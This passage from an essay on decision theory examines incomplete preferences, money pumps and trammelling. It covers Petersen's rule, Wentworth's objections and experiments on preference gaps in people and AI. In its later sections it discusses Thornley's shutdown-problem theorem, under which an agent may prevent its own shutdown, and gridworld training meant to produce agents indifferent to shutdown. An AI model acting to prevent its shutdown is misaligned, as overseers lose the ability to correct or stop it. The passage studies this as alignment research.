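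This answers the argument as Wentworth and Lorell first put it. The donor loses something by using her vetoes, but she can drop them without settling on a weight. Wentworth was not fully satisfied, and objected that a better decision rule does not necessarily preserve the gap in an agent's behaviour. Whichever of the three policies the donor picks, an observer will see her make a series of swaps that fits a single weight.

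## Whether following a plan amounts to completing one's preferences

A donor who compares whole policies avoids the loss that Wentworth and Lorell described, but her swaps are then consistent with a single weighting of her ends. If that always happens, choosing well is in practice much the same as completing one's preferences. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a general rule for choosing among plans and argues that an agent can follow it while its preferences remain incomplete.

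### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen wants an agent to be *unexploitable*, meaning that no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic*, meaning that it avoids non-forcing pumps and never passes up a sure gain. Any opportunistic agent is unexploitable.

The proposed rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, has two parts:

1. Among the plans still open, the agent finds those that are strongly maximal now. The donor's preferences are transitive, so for her these are simply the plans whose results she doesn't disprefer to that of another open plan.
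2. If some of these plans were also acceptable at the outset and others weren't, because a plan available then dominated them, the agent drops the ones that weren't.

It may follow any plan that is left.

Gustafsson's four-step pump is a good test. At the outset, the donor could end up with any of five projects, but only A and B are acceptable, because each of the other three is a worse version of A or B.

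| Step | Results still open | Acceptable now | Acceptable at the outset too | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B | Go on |
| 2 | A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B | Go on |
| 3 | B, A, B− | A, B | A, B | Take B or go on |
| 4 | A, B− | A, B− | A | Keep A |

She ends up with A or B and pays nothing. The second part of the rule affects only step 4. There she has no preference between A and B−, and the rule excludes B− because she could have had B earlier. Gustafsson would object, as he did to conservative resoluteness, that B is unavailable by then and should no longer count.

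Petersen's rule never makes the donor choose against a preference, because it starts from what she prefers now. Thornley's original policy went wrong when she gave up A for a gamble, won only a small clinic and was then offered A−. Under Petersen's rule she takes A−, because keeping the small clinic fails the first part of the rule.

### What the theorems cover

Petersen gives results for several ways of choosing over time, including *naive choice*, in which the agent looks ahead over the whole decision tree, starts on its favourite plan, and may replan at every step. All the results assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

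| How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, by strong maximality | No chance events | No forcing pump works on it |
| Naively, by Petersen's rule | No chance events | It can reach every result that was acceptable at the outset, and no others |
| Naively, by Petersen's rule | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's later plans | Its later choices agree with its earlier plans |
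| By backward induction, using Petersen's rule | No chance events | It reaches a result that was acceptable at the outset |
| By backward induction, using Petersen's rule | Any chance events | Its later choices agree with its earlier plans |
| Resolutely | None beyond those above | It never carries out a plan that was worse at the outset |

The results with chance events also assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that it values a plan that passes through a chance event by averaging over what the plan leads to in each case. Petersen doesn't prove the resolute result formally, because it follows from what resoluteness means.

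The result for myopic agents is consistent with Gustafsson's, because his pump forces the payment only from someone who looks ahead and follows the precaution principle, which a myopic agent doesn't do. Petersen also counts a pump as forcing only if every step follows from the agent's preferences. By that standard, a pump that includes a choice between two permissible options is non-forcing, even if a principle of caution favors one of them.

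The theorems show that a consistent rule exists and that following it protects the agent, but not that rationality requires following it, which a defender of separability will deny. Whether rationality requires it hardly matters for the predictive claim.

### Splitting the problem at a tie

Backward induction normally needs a single best move at each later step. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, proposes a method for agents who violate independence to use when two later moves are equally good. The agent splits the problem into versions, one for each tied move. In each version, it assumes that it will make that move if it gets there, and reasons backwards as usual. It then compares the resulting plans and picks the best.

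Petersen applies the same procedure to preferential gaps. In the broker's original two-step scheme, the donor has a gap at step 2 between staying with B and going back to A−:

- If she assumes she would go back, redirecting her pledge leads to A−, so she keeps A.
- If she assumes she would stay, redirecting leads to B, so she may keep A or redirect.

The surviving plans lead to A or B, and she never plans on A−.

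This assumes that an agent will follow a plan as long as it has no reason to depart from it. Rabinowicz accepts that splitting is unsuitable if one can't rule out such departures, and suggests that the agent might then treat the tied moves as equally likely. That wouldn't protect the donor, because an even chance of A− and B averages (5.4, 5.5), and she has no preference between that and A. She might therefore redirect her pledge and then go back. Petersen's rule prevents this by requiring her to drop A− at step 2.

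For some agents, splitting isn't enough even at the planning stage. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol equal, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Suppose she can give the prize to Carol now, or wait and then choose between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, she sees that she would choose Ann over Bob, so at the first step she compares Carol with Ann, has no preference, and may choose Carol. But strong maximality applied to all three students permits only Ann, because Carol is ranked equal to Bob, who is ranked below Ann. The teacher doesn't compare Carol with Bob when she works backwards, because she has already ruled him out.

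Petersen traces the failure to strong maximality's lack of a property called *Set Expansion*. A rule with this property that permits two options from a small menu can't permit only one of them when the menu grows. Strong maximality lets the teacher choose Ann or Carol when those are the only two, but only Ann once Bob is added. Under Petersen's rule she must also consider which plans were acceptable at the outset, when Bob was still available, and this excludes Carol.

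How serious the failure is depends on what one thinks of the example. The teacher doesn't prefer Ann to Carol, so she loses something only by the standard of strong maximality. The donor isn't affected, because her preferences are transitive. Anything she drops is worse than something she keeps, and the better option excludes everything the dropped one would have excluded.

In a later talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) presented a related result, that ordinary maximality with backward induction can't guarantee consistency over time even when preferences have no cycles. Petersen also has a paper on the same subject forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, according to the philosophy directory PhilPeople. It characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

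### The mule and the direction it walks in

*Trammelling* is the process by which an agent with incomplete preferences comes to behave as if they were complete. Petersen's rule seems to lead to it. Once the donor has redirected her pledge, she will reliably choose B over A−, although she has no preference between them. Someone who saw only this step would conclude that she puts less than 0.51 of the weight on health. After enough such steps, perhaps only one weight would be consistent with her choices.

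Petersen answers this in a part of the article written with Eric Chen. They start from Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they make mandatory and what the agent chooses. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we learn that her preferences allowed the banana, not that they ruled out the apple. Something other than preference may explain her choice, such as how the options were presented or a social convention.

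Petersen and Chen apply this to plans. At the outset, the donor's preferences permitted her to end up with A or B, but not A−. She picked B. When she later chooses B over A−, she is carrying out that plan, and her preferences are no more complete than before. They compare her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to go either way.

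On this view, a further set of offers continues the same decision tree. If the donor thought more offers might come, she already had a plan for them, and the same reasoning applies.

This argument is about how to describe the donor, and Petersen says it isn't a formal result. It works well for a short decision tree. Redirecting the pledge and staying with B is consistent with any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.5, so the donor has chosen a project without choosing a weight.

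But a foreseen offer can also restrict the steps she takes. When the broker offers to swap A for B and then B for the better clinic A+, Petersen's rule requires her to accept the first swap even though she can't rank A and B, as the amended version of Thornley's policy did. A commenter on LessWrong took this as a sign that the gap no longer serves its purpose. Petersen replied that the rule leaves the donor free to end up with either B or A+. Both points are correct. Petersen's matters to the donor, who cares only about the result, and the commenter's matters to someone who hoped that she would never go out of her way to move between clinics and reserves.

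### Options nobody had thought of

The argument about plans doesn't cover an agent that meets options it never considered, because it can't have planned for them. For this case, Petersen proves some limits on trammelling in trees without chance events.

If the tree grows but gains no new results, there is no trammelling. Suppose the donor believes that redirecting her pledge to B is final, and the broker then surprises her by offering to undo it for free. The only possible results are still A and B, and she may choose either.

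New outcomes can trammel her. Suppose the surprise offer is A−. Petersen extends the rule by attaching the new choice to the end of the old tree and asking what was acceptable in the enlarged tree. The extended rule excludes A−, because she could have kept A, so she now reliably chooses B over A−. Petersen counts this as genuine trammelling, because she never made an earlier choice between A, A− and B that she could now be carrying out.

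The limit depends on *comparability classes*. Suppose the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then, however many surprises it meets, it remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes when they are available. For example, a donor might rank ten clinics from best to worst and rank ten reserves the same way, but never compare a clinic with a reserve. She will always be free to choose between the best clinic and the best reserve.

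This guarantee is weak, because she starts with 100 gaps, one for each pairing of a clinic with a reserve, and the theorem ensures only that at least one of them remains. If she has turned down the best clinic and is then offered the other nine, she will refuse each of them in favour of the best reserve.

The theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, which fails for the donor with a range of weights. She prefers a project scoring (10, 10) to both A and B but can't compare A with B, so her projects don't fall into separate classes. Another of Petersen's results does apply to her, and it leaves her free to choose among options she can't rank, provided she prefers no other option to any of them. But this condition covers every option she has preferences about, including those she may never be offered. She would prefer a big enough project to any given one, so she never meets the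 condition.

Thornley's policy is never to choose anything worse than what one has turned down. When a reader asked whether this would eventually make an agent's preferences complete, he gave an answer more useful to someone like the donor. An agent acts as if its preferences were complete once, for every pair of options it can't rank, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. That might take a very long time or never happen. For example, after turning down A, the donor refuses every clinic worse than A, but she can still choose freely between B and any clinic at least as good as A.

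Petersen requires transitive preferences for the results about new options, though not for the result about trees that grow without adding any. An agent with intransitive preferences might choose something at the outset and then find, when new options appear, that its choice was a mistake any complete ranking would have prevented.

### Wentworth's rejoinder

A couple of months after the article appeared, Wentworth replied that Petersen had proved something about the wrong notion of trammelling. On his reading, an agent that follows the rule picks one of the permissible plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth didn't think it mattered that nobody knows in advance which plan the agent will pick. He argued that everyone would call it trammelling if an agent's preferences gradually became complete in an unpredictable direction,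 and that the rule merely makes this happen immediately.

Petersen answered that trammelling means having fewer permissible options after repeated choices. In that sense, an agent that has allowed for every offer it might meet is never trammelled, and unexpected offers can trammel an agent only to a limited degree. If the donor picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B, she may still pick A+ when she meets the same menu again. Someone who inferred from her first choice that she preferred B would then predict her second choice wrongly.

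Wentworth then restated his concern in terms of behaviour. He was interested in agents that never spend resources to cause or prevent the press of a shutdown button, whatever preferences someone has written into them. An agent could have gaps in its written preferences, follow a good decision rule, and still act as if it had no gaps. Petersen agreed that the rule alone doesn't produce the behaviour Wentworth wanted, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to produce it.

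Another reader suggested a simpler description, in which an agent with gaps and transitive preferences in effect picks a utility function at random before each game and then plays by it. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. The description fits the donor in the broker's scheme well. If she drew a weight at random between 0.4 and 0.6, she would fund B when the weight was below 0.5 and A when it was above, and she would never end up with A−.

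Another reader argued that anyone who could build an agent with gaps that follows Petersen's rule could just as easily build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which wouldn't need the rule and would often be simpler and more natural. This is true of the donor, who could replace her range of weights and her record of what was once acceptable with a single weight, such as 0.5. But this would only save her effort, because under Petersen's rule she already prefers no other result she could have had to the one she gets. A designer who wants the gap for its own sake also can't use the complete agent.

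### Behaviour that could reveal a gap

If the donor's choices can never differ from those of someone with complete preferences, it hardly matters which description is right. Petersen gives an example with two separate menus where they do differ. The first menu contains A, A+ and B, and the second contains A+, B and B+, where B+ is a slightly better reserve than B. A donor with incomplete preferences may choose B from the first menu and A+ from the second.

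No fixed ranking allows both choices. If she regards B as at least as good as A+, she must prefer B+ to A+, so she can't choose A+ from the second menu. *Why Not Subagents?* uses the term *strong incompleteness* for the underlying pattern, in which an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either.

The donor could still be using a die, since drawing a weight of 0.45 for the first menu and 0.55 for the second would lead to the same two choices. But she might do at least two other things that drawing a new weight for each menu wouldn't explain.

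One test involves Project C, the park with a small health centre. Maximality permits her to choose C from a menu of A, B and C, although she prefers an even gamble on A and B to C. Any utility function that respects this preference gives A and B a higher average value than C, so it ranks at least one of them above C. So if she chooses C from the menu and the gamble over C, she isn't maximising any utility function, drawn or otherwise. A donor who never chooses C may still have gaps in her preferences, as one who follows Levi's rule does.

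The other concerns what she will pay. Suppose she redirects her pledge to B, and a clerical error sends it back to A. She can pay to have the error corrected, but the fee turns B into B−. A donor who had drawn a weight of 0.45 would pay, because at that weight B− scores 5.64 and A scores 5.25. A donor with a gap has no preference between A and B−, and may leave the money where it is. If she does, choosing B at first didn't give her a preference for it.

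Thornley raised a similar possibility in the discussion with Wentworth. An agent must reliably choose B over A− to avoid the broker's loss, but it may not do the other things that usually come with a preference, such as spending resources to make B more likely. Such spending is the behaviour that matters for a shutdown button. Petersen's theorems also leave it open, since they concern which results are permissible, and a donor who can't rank A and B− may pay the fee every time.

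### One life as one tree

All these tests treat the donor's choices as separate problems. Petersen and Chen's own argument, that later decisions continue the same tree, makes it harder to do so. Suppose she knows from the start that she will face both menus, and she cares only about the total she achieves for each end. Leaving out A, which is worse than A+, and B from the second menu, which is worse than B+, she has four possible plans:

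| First menu | Second menu | Total (health, woodland) | Weights on health that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ | (16.4, 6) | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| A+ | B+ | (11.2, 11.2) | About 0.49 to 0.5 |
| B | B+ | (6, 16.2) | 0.4 to about 0.49 |
| B | A+ | (11.2, 11) | None |

The last plan is the pattern that revealed her gap when the menus were separate. It is now dominated, because choosing A+ and then B+ would give her the same amount of health and 0.2 more woodland. Petersen's rule therefore forbids it, and also forbids her to fund Project C twice when she could fund a clinic and a reserve.

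The longer the decision tree, the fewer weights fit the plan she picks. Two menus at least narrow the range of weights, and with hundreds of small grants the argument for a fixed exchange rate leaves very few. Wentworth's description is therefore nearly true of a donor who foresees her whole life and adds up its results. She settles on something very like a weight at the first step and keeps to it. Petersen and Chen can still say that she was free to settle on another, but nobody will observe her doing so, since she has only one life.

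That holds only if she adds up results across grants. If she judged each grant by itself, B followed by A+ would not be a mistake, and she would have no more reason to complete her preferences over a long life than over a short one.

It also depends on foresight. Suppose she thinks the first menu is the only one and chooses B, then is surprised by the second. She can now reach (11.2, 11) by choosing A+, or (6, 16.2) by choosing B+, and she can't rank these totals. The better plan of A+ followed by B+ is no longer available. Petersen's extended rule doesn't penalize her for missing it either, because the rule ignores new options that might have appeared on branches she had already left. She may therefore choose A+, and an observer would see two choices that no single weight fits.

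## What people and trained AI agents do with options they cannot rank

The predictive claim is that capable agents will stop making choices that no single weight fits, like the surprised donor's. Economists have run experiments to test whether people have gaps in their preferences. This is hard to test mainly because someone who has to pick an option will pick one whether she prefers it, is indifferent, or cannot rank the options.

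### Paying to put off a choice

One way to distinguish incomparability from indifference is to let people postpone the choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked subjects to choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Subjects attended two sessions and could leave the choice until the second, but earned a small bonus for committing in the first. Someone who is indifferent should pick either option and take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treated giving up the bonus as evidence of a gap in the subject's preferences, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, adds that the amount of indecision was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

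This interpretation assumes that people put off a choice only because they can't rank the options. But a subject may also wait because she expects to learn more about her own tastes, or because she likes to keep her options open. The donor would have neither reason to wait. Unless the subjects learned something useful between sessions, those who paid to wait accepted the kind of loss the donor would suffer by waiting a month and then funding the clinic.

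In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also let some subjects pay a small cost to defer, this time with real goods. When these subjects did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of subjects who had to choose every time.

### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let people choose between two urns or leave the choice to a fair random device. Each urn held 100 balls, and subjects won €15 if a ball drawn from the selected urn was their chosen colour, red or black. They knew the mix of colours in the first urn but not in the second. Over 21 decisions, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls.

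Each step makes the known urn slightly better or worse, so the series works like a repeated souring test. Someone with a single estimate of her chances in the unknown urn can be indifferent at one step at most, but someone with a range of estimates may be unable to rank the urns at several steps.

Of the 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 who had made plainly bad choices at one of the two extremes. Among the other 35, 48 per cent used the random device at least twice. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because when a separate group chose between the known urn and a sure €7.50, 90 per cent of those analysed used the device at most once.

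However, some people may like randomising. Betting partly on each urn is a hedge, and someone with complete preferences can prefer it to either bet. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of their original participants had departed from the tested models of complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. So the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants pointed to gaps rather than a taste for randomising.

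*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) used a stricter test. Its 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could randomise between the bets. They also stated, as a number or a range, what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as each bet. Even very flexible models of complete preferences rule out some combinations of these answers.

Subjects randomised in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these cases and a taste for hedging another 38 per cent. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 per cent to gaps in subjects' preferences. They regard this as a minimum, because someone with such gaps can still make choices that fit a complete ranking.

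The most telling comparison is between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same difference in area:

| Subjects' responses | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly an even chance | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Answers that even the most flexible complete-preference model rules out | 19% | 28% |

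The two tasks were about equally hard to get right, but subjects more often treated the squares as tied and the rectangles as impossible to rank. Comparing two squares only requires comparing their sides. One rectangle can be taller but narrower than another, so the subject has to weigh height against width, much as the donor weighs health against woodland.

Still, these subjects wanted only money, and measuring with a ruler would have settled their choice. The preference gaps in the urn and shape experiments come from imprecise beliefs, whereas the donor's come from imprecise values.

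### Letting people say that they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) studied a case closer to the donor's. They asked 639 people to compare money gambles, with four possible answers: the first gamble is better, the second is better, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. They used an algorithm to estimate each person's tastes from the answers, and sometimes paid her according to the estimate. The algorithm skipped any question she said she couldn't answer, so she had a reason not to guess.

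About 39 per cent of subjects said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Imprecise beliefs weren't the main cause, because 37 per cent of another group of subjects still said this at least once after learning the exact probabilities.

People also distinguished not knowing how two options compared from finding them exactly the same. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent said the two were the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. The gambles people called the same were usually similar, while those they said they couldn't compare were further apart. We would expect this if people cannot rank options when a large gain in one respect comes with a large loss in another.

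Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that subjects who wanted to randomise had no way to tell the algorithm so. The second objection matters less here than in the urn experiments, because subjects could report a gap in their preferences without choosing a coin toss. Nielsen and Rigotti found no sign that subjects were gaming the payment scheme.

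Their subjects then made the same comparisons again without the last two answers. In 14 per cent of the cases where subjects had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble. If each reversal reveals a hidden gap in preferences, 98 per cent of subjects had gaps. But this figure is much weaker evidence than the 39 per cent, because people also reverse their choices through inattention or a change of mood. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that many studies find people choosing differently when they face the same risky decision again.

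### How much inconsistency costs

The same ambiguity affects experiments in which people divide a budget. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at different prices. Only 20 subjects made choices that some utility function could fully explain.

Dembo and colleagues separate two kinds of inconsistency. In a pairwise reversal, someone picks X over an affordable Y on one occasion and Y over an affordable X on another, and at least one of the rejected bundles costs less than the one she picked. They count this as a failure of completeness, and a longer cycle with no such reversal inside it as a failure of transitivity. The median subject had four pairwise reversals, and 25 subjects also had longer cycles of this sort.

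So people depart from both axioms, but a pairwise reversal counts as a failure of completeness only by definition. A reversal can come from someone who has a complete ranking and makes one mistake, or from someone who cannot rank the two options, and the experiment doesn't show which was true of its subjects.

Dembo and colleagues measure how much subjects lose through inconsistent choices by calculating how far each budget would have to shrink before the inconsistencies disappeared. The required reduction was 3.6 per cent for the median subject and under 14 per cent for nine in ten. If people lose this little, they have little incentive to find and fill the gaps in their preferences, especially when nobody tells them about the losses.

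In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked subjects which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. The rules included transitivity and independence but not completeness, which would be hard to test in this way because a subject who always picks something never visibly breaks it.

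Forcing people to choose doesn't reliably make their rankings coherent. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0 per cent of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of the strict preferences people stated when they could decline to rank. Including violations that involve reported ties raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent, so the difference may be small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if having to decide made people more coherent.

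### Training an agent to have a gap

Developers can influence whether an artificial agent develops gaps in its preferences. Thornley wants to create one deliberately because of a theorem about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, which include transitive preferences and planning by backward induction. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will cause its shutdown if it expects to do better by being off.

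Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent that was indifferent between stopping after four steps and after eight would start protecting itself as soon as the longer run offered a little more of what it wanted.

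In 2024, Thornley and several co-authors tried to train such agents in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. The agent could delay its shutdown by stepping on a particular square. With a fixed reward per coin, it would learn to do this whenever the longer run offered more coins.

They changed the reward in two ways. They scored the coins as a fraction of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a longer run earned nothing extra. They also had the agent play a series of rounds, and cut its reward whenever it repeated a length from an earlier round. The agent couldn't remember earlier rounds, so it couldn't simply alternate lengths.

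A simplified case with two rounds shows why this teaches the agent to choose at random. Suppose it always collects every coin it can, earning 1 per round, and loses 0.1 if it repeats a length. If it always chooses the long run, it earns 1.9. If it chooses the long run with probability *p*, it repeats itself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so its expected reward is

2 − 0.1 × [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

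This is highest, at 1.95, when *p* is one half. The trained agents learned to choose the two lengths about equally often and to collect coins effectively in both.

Because of the fractional scoring, adding a coin to the longer run gives the agent no reason to favour it, as expected if the agent has a preference gap between the two lengths. But the result has the same rival explanation as Cettolin and Riedl's. The training rewarded variety, so the agent could instead have complete preferences over whole series of rounds and like a mixture of lengths. The difference would matter if the agent could give something up to keep the two lengths equally likely. An agent that likes mixtures might do so, and might therefore interfere with its shutdown button, while an agent with only a gap would have no reason to.

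The result counts against a strong form of the predictive claim, that training inevitably removes gaps in preferences. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and here choosing at random earned more. But the agents were very simple, and they never met a broker who could exploit their random choices.

### What language models' answers measure

The best-known evidence for the predictive claim comes from large language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, and tested whether a single utility function could fit the answers. They found that more capable models gave more coherent answers, choosing more decisively and producing fewer preference cycles.

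Mazeika and colleagues required a model to choose one of two outcomes. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. A donor who chose the clinic half the time and the reserve half the time would therefore get a low score, whether she was indifferent between them or unable to rank them. If she was unable to rank them but always chose the reserve, she would get a perfect score.

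So the measure doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference, or a preference from a fixed habit. To find a gap, one would also have to apply the souring test to the model's answers. Nielsen and Rigotti also let people say they didn't know, because forced choices alone have the same limitation.

The fall in cycles is better evidence of coherence, since choosing at random would produce many of them. But agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid cycles too. Suppose the donor always picks the reserve over the clinic, the clinic over its worse version, and the reserve over that worse version. Her answers form a perfect ranking, but they don't show whether she would pay anything to get the reserve.

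The predictive claim relies on gaps in preferences putting an agent at a disadvantage, but a model that answers a questionnaire is no worse off for being undecided. The trend towards steadier answers may instead arise because models understand the questions better, or because their training favoured definite answers.

### What would test the prediction

A direct test would expose people or artificial agents to losses caused by their preference gaps. Experimenters could make them repeated offers like the broker's, show them what they had lost, and then check whether the gaps remained by slightly improving each option. If the gaps closed only when the losses were large, that would strongly support the predictive claim. If the subjects kept their gaps but learned to refuse worse versions of options they had turned down, that would support Thornley's reply.

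Even a clear result wouldn't settle the normative claim. Gustafsson allows that many people may be irrational, and his opponents could accept that every successful agent completes its preferences but say that this is only a convenient way to avoid losses. Evidence that people wanted to revise their preferences after seeing a money pump would be more relevant, because it would show which principles they accept on reflection. But those people would still have to decide whether their mistake was having incomplete preferences or accepting the broker's offers.

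## Whether the pressure to complete selects a completion

Suppose that one of these coherence arguments succeeds after all, and the donor must fill the gaps in her preferences by adopting a particular ranking of the clinic and the reserve. If the argument also settled which ranking she must adopt, coherence would determine how much health and woodland matter to her; if it didn't, something else would have to determine that.

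### Three rankings that all escape

The donor has three completions of A, A− and B without ties, and each protects her from the money pumps:

| Ranking, best first | Weight on health | Result of the broker's two-step scheme | Result if she first picks which pair to face (A− or B, or A or B−) | Result of the Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, A− | 0.4 to 0.5 | B | B | B |
| A, B, A− | 0.5 to about 0.51 | A | A | A |
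| A, A−, B | About 0.51 to 0.6 | A | A | A |

A donor who has a complete ranking and looks ahead gets whichever available result she ranks highest, so she never ends up with A− when she could have A. This is also true if she ranks B equal to A, at a weight of exactly 0.5, or equal to A−, at about 0.51. The pumps therefore give her no reason to prefer one of these rankings to another.

The principle that Gustafsson calls preferential invulnerability rules out any combination of preferences that would force someone, in some possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality. It also doesn't determine which preferences should replace that combination.

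### What a completion has to keep

A completion keeps all the donor's strict preferences, so she must give some weight to both health and woodland. If she gave health none, A and A− would both score 3, and she would no longer prefer A. Woodland needs some weight because she also prefers A to an otherwise identical clinic with less woodland.

Her other preferences further restrict how she can complete her ranking. She prefers the reserve to a small clinic scoring (6, 3), because the reserve scores higher at every weight in her range. A weight of 0.65 would reverse that preference, since the small clinic would score 4.95 and the reserve 4.75. Every weight outside the range reverses some preference of this kind, so if she completes her preferences by settling on a weight, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

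An agent with fewer preferences has less protection against extreme completions. Suppose a second donor has the same two ends but prefers one project to another only if it is better for one end and no worse for the other. She could put a weight of 0.001 on health and keep every preference she has, but she would then give up 900 points of health for one of woodland. If she didn't mind violating continuity, she could rank projects by woodland alone and use health only to break ties.

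The money pumps don't explain why the first donor should keep her existing preferences. If she came to rank A− above A and stuck to that ranking, nobody could make her pay for nothing by her new standards. *Why Not Subagents?* gives a reason, at least for the predictive claim. In its argument, an agent changes its preferences because its original preferences favor the change, so it has no motive to reverse any of them.

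### Picks, first choices and lotteries

The donor could just pick a weight. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) describes something similar for people with imprecise beliefs. Such a person can use Petersen's rule to find the permissible plans and then pick one, and any of these picks would be coherent.

She could also let her first grant decide. If she funds the reserve instead of the clinic, her choice fits any weight from 0.4 to 0.5. Suppose she next chooses between the reserve and a larger clinic, Project E, which scores (9, 3). The two tie at a weight of about 0.455, so funding E leaves the weights from 0.455 to 0.5, and funding the reserve leaves those from 0.4 to 0.455. Ten choices that each halved the range would leave an interval 0.0002 wide. An economist measuring her utility would ask much the same questions, but would expect her answers to reveal a weight she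 already had, whereas here her answers create it.

The first grant probably should not bind her at all. Gustafsson's argument for completeness depends on decision-tree separability, which implies that a project she can no longer fund gives her no reason to choose one way now. A defender of that argument can say that she must have a settled ranking, but not that she must adopt the one that fits last year's grant.

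A lottery may seem fairer, but she would have to choose the odds. Several equally natural ways of drawing a ranking give different chances of putting the reserve first:

| What the draw treats as equally likely | Chance that B comes first |
|---|---|
| Each of the three rankings without ties | 33% |
| Every weight on health from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |
| Every price of a health point in woodland points, from 0.67 to 1.5 | 40% |
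| Every price of a woodland point in health points, from 0.67 to 1.5 | 60% |

Her preferences don't determine which odds she should use either. A fair coin toss between the clinic and the reserve averages (5.5, 5.5), and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the clinic averages (6.5, 4.5). The fair toss scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and lower at 0.6, so she has a preferential gap between the two lotteries, as she does between the projects.

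### Expected offers and the division of gains

The contract between the health member and the woodland member looks more promising because, by the donor's own preferences, it is better than their vetoes. In the equal-chances case, where offers of B for A− and of A for B are equally common, the vetoes give the health member 5.44 and the woodland member 5.46.

Suppose she always swaps A− for B, and swaps B for A at some rate *q*:

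1. Her average result is (3 + 2.5*q*, 8 − 2.5*q*).
2. The health member scores this at 5 + 0.5*q*, which is above 5.44 when *q* is above 0.88.
3. The woodland member scores it at 6 − 0.5*q*, which is above 5.46 at every rate up to 1.
4. Scores change in a straight line with the weight, so any rate above 0.88 and up to 1 is an improvement at every weight in her range.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, the members draw their random numbers once, when they sign. At a rate of 0.9, she would then have a 90 per cent chance of ranking the projects A, B, A− from that point on, and a 10 per cent chance of putting B first. She has no preference between any two rates in the permitted range, because a higher rate is better for health and a lower one for woodland.

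Wentworth and Lorell's recipe gives a rate of 1 here, but they use it to show that an improvement exists, not that it is unique. For agents with many gaps, they write that "we haven't established which distribution of preferences the system will end up sampling from" and that the remaining problem is one of bargaining.

A rule for dividing the gain could settle the rate:

| Rule | Rate of swapping B for A | Health member's gain | Woodland member's gain |
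|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the gain goes to woodland | Just above 0.88 | Almost 0 | Almost 0.10 |
| Equal gains | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equal final scores | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Largest total gain | Any rate above 0.88 and up to 1 | 0.10 minus woodland's gain | 0.10 minus health's gain |

On a real committee, fairness or bargaining power might decide between these rules. But the two members of the donor's committee are only a way of describing her preferences, so she can't ask them what they would accept.

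The range also depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she had been tossing a fair coin whenever she lacked a preference, both members could gain only at a rate above 0.94. If she compares whole plans instead of starting from her vetoes, even a rate of 0 is permissible.

The weights that fit a contract depend on the projects on offer. The original contract fits weights from 0.5 to about 0.51. If the donor's values stay the same but the offers instead involve the larger clinic E and a slightly worse version, E−, which scores (8.8, 3), the corresponding contract fits weights from about 0.455 to 0.463.

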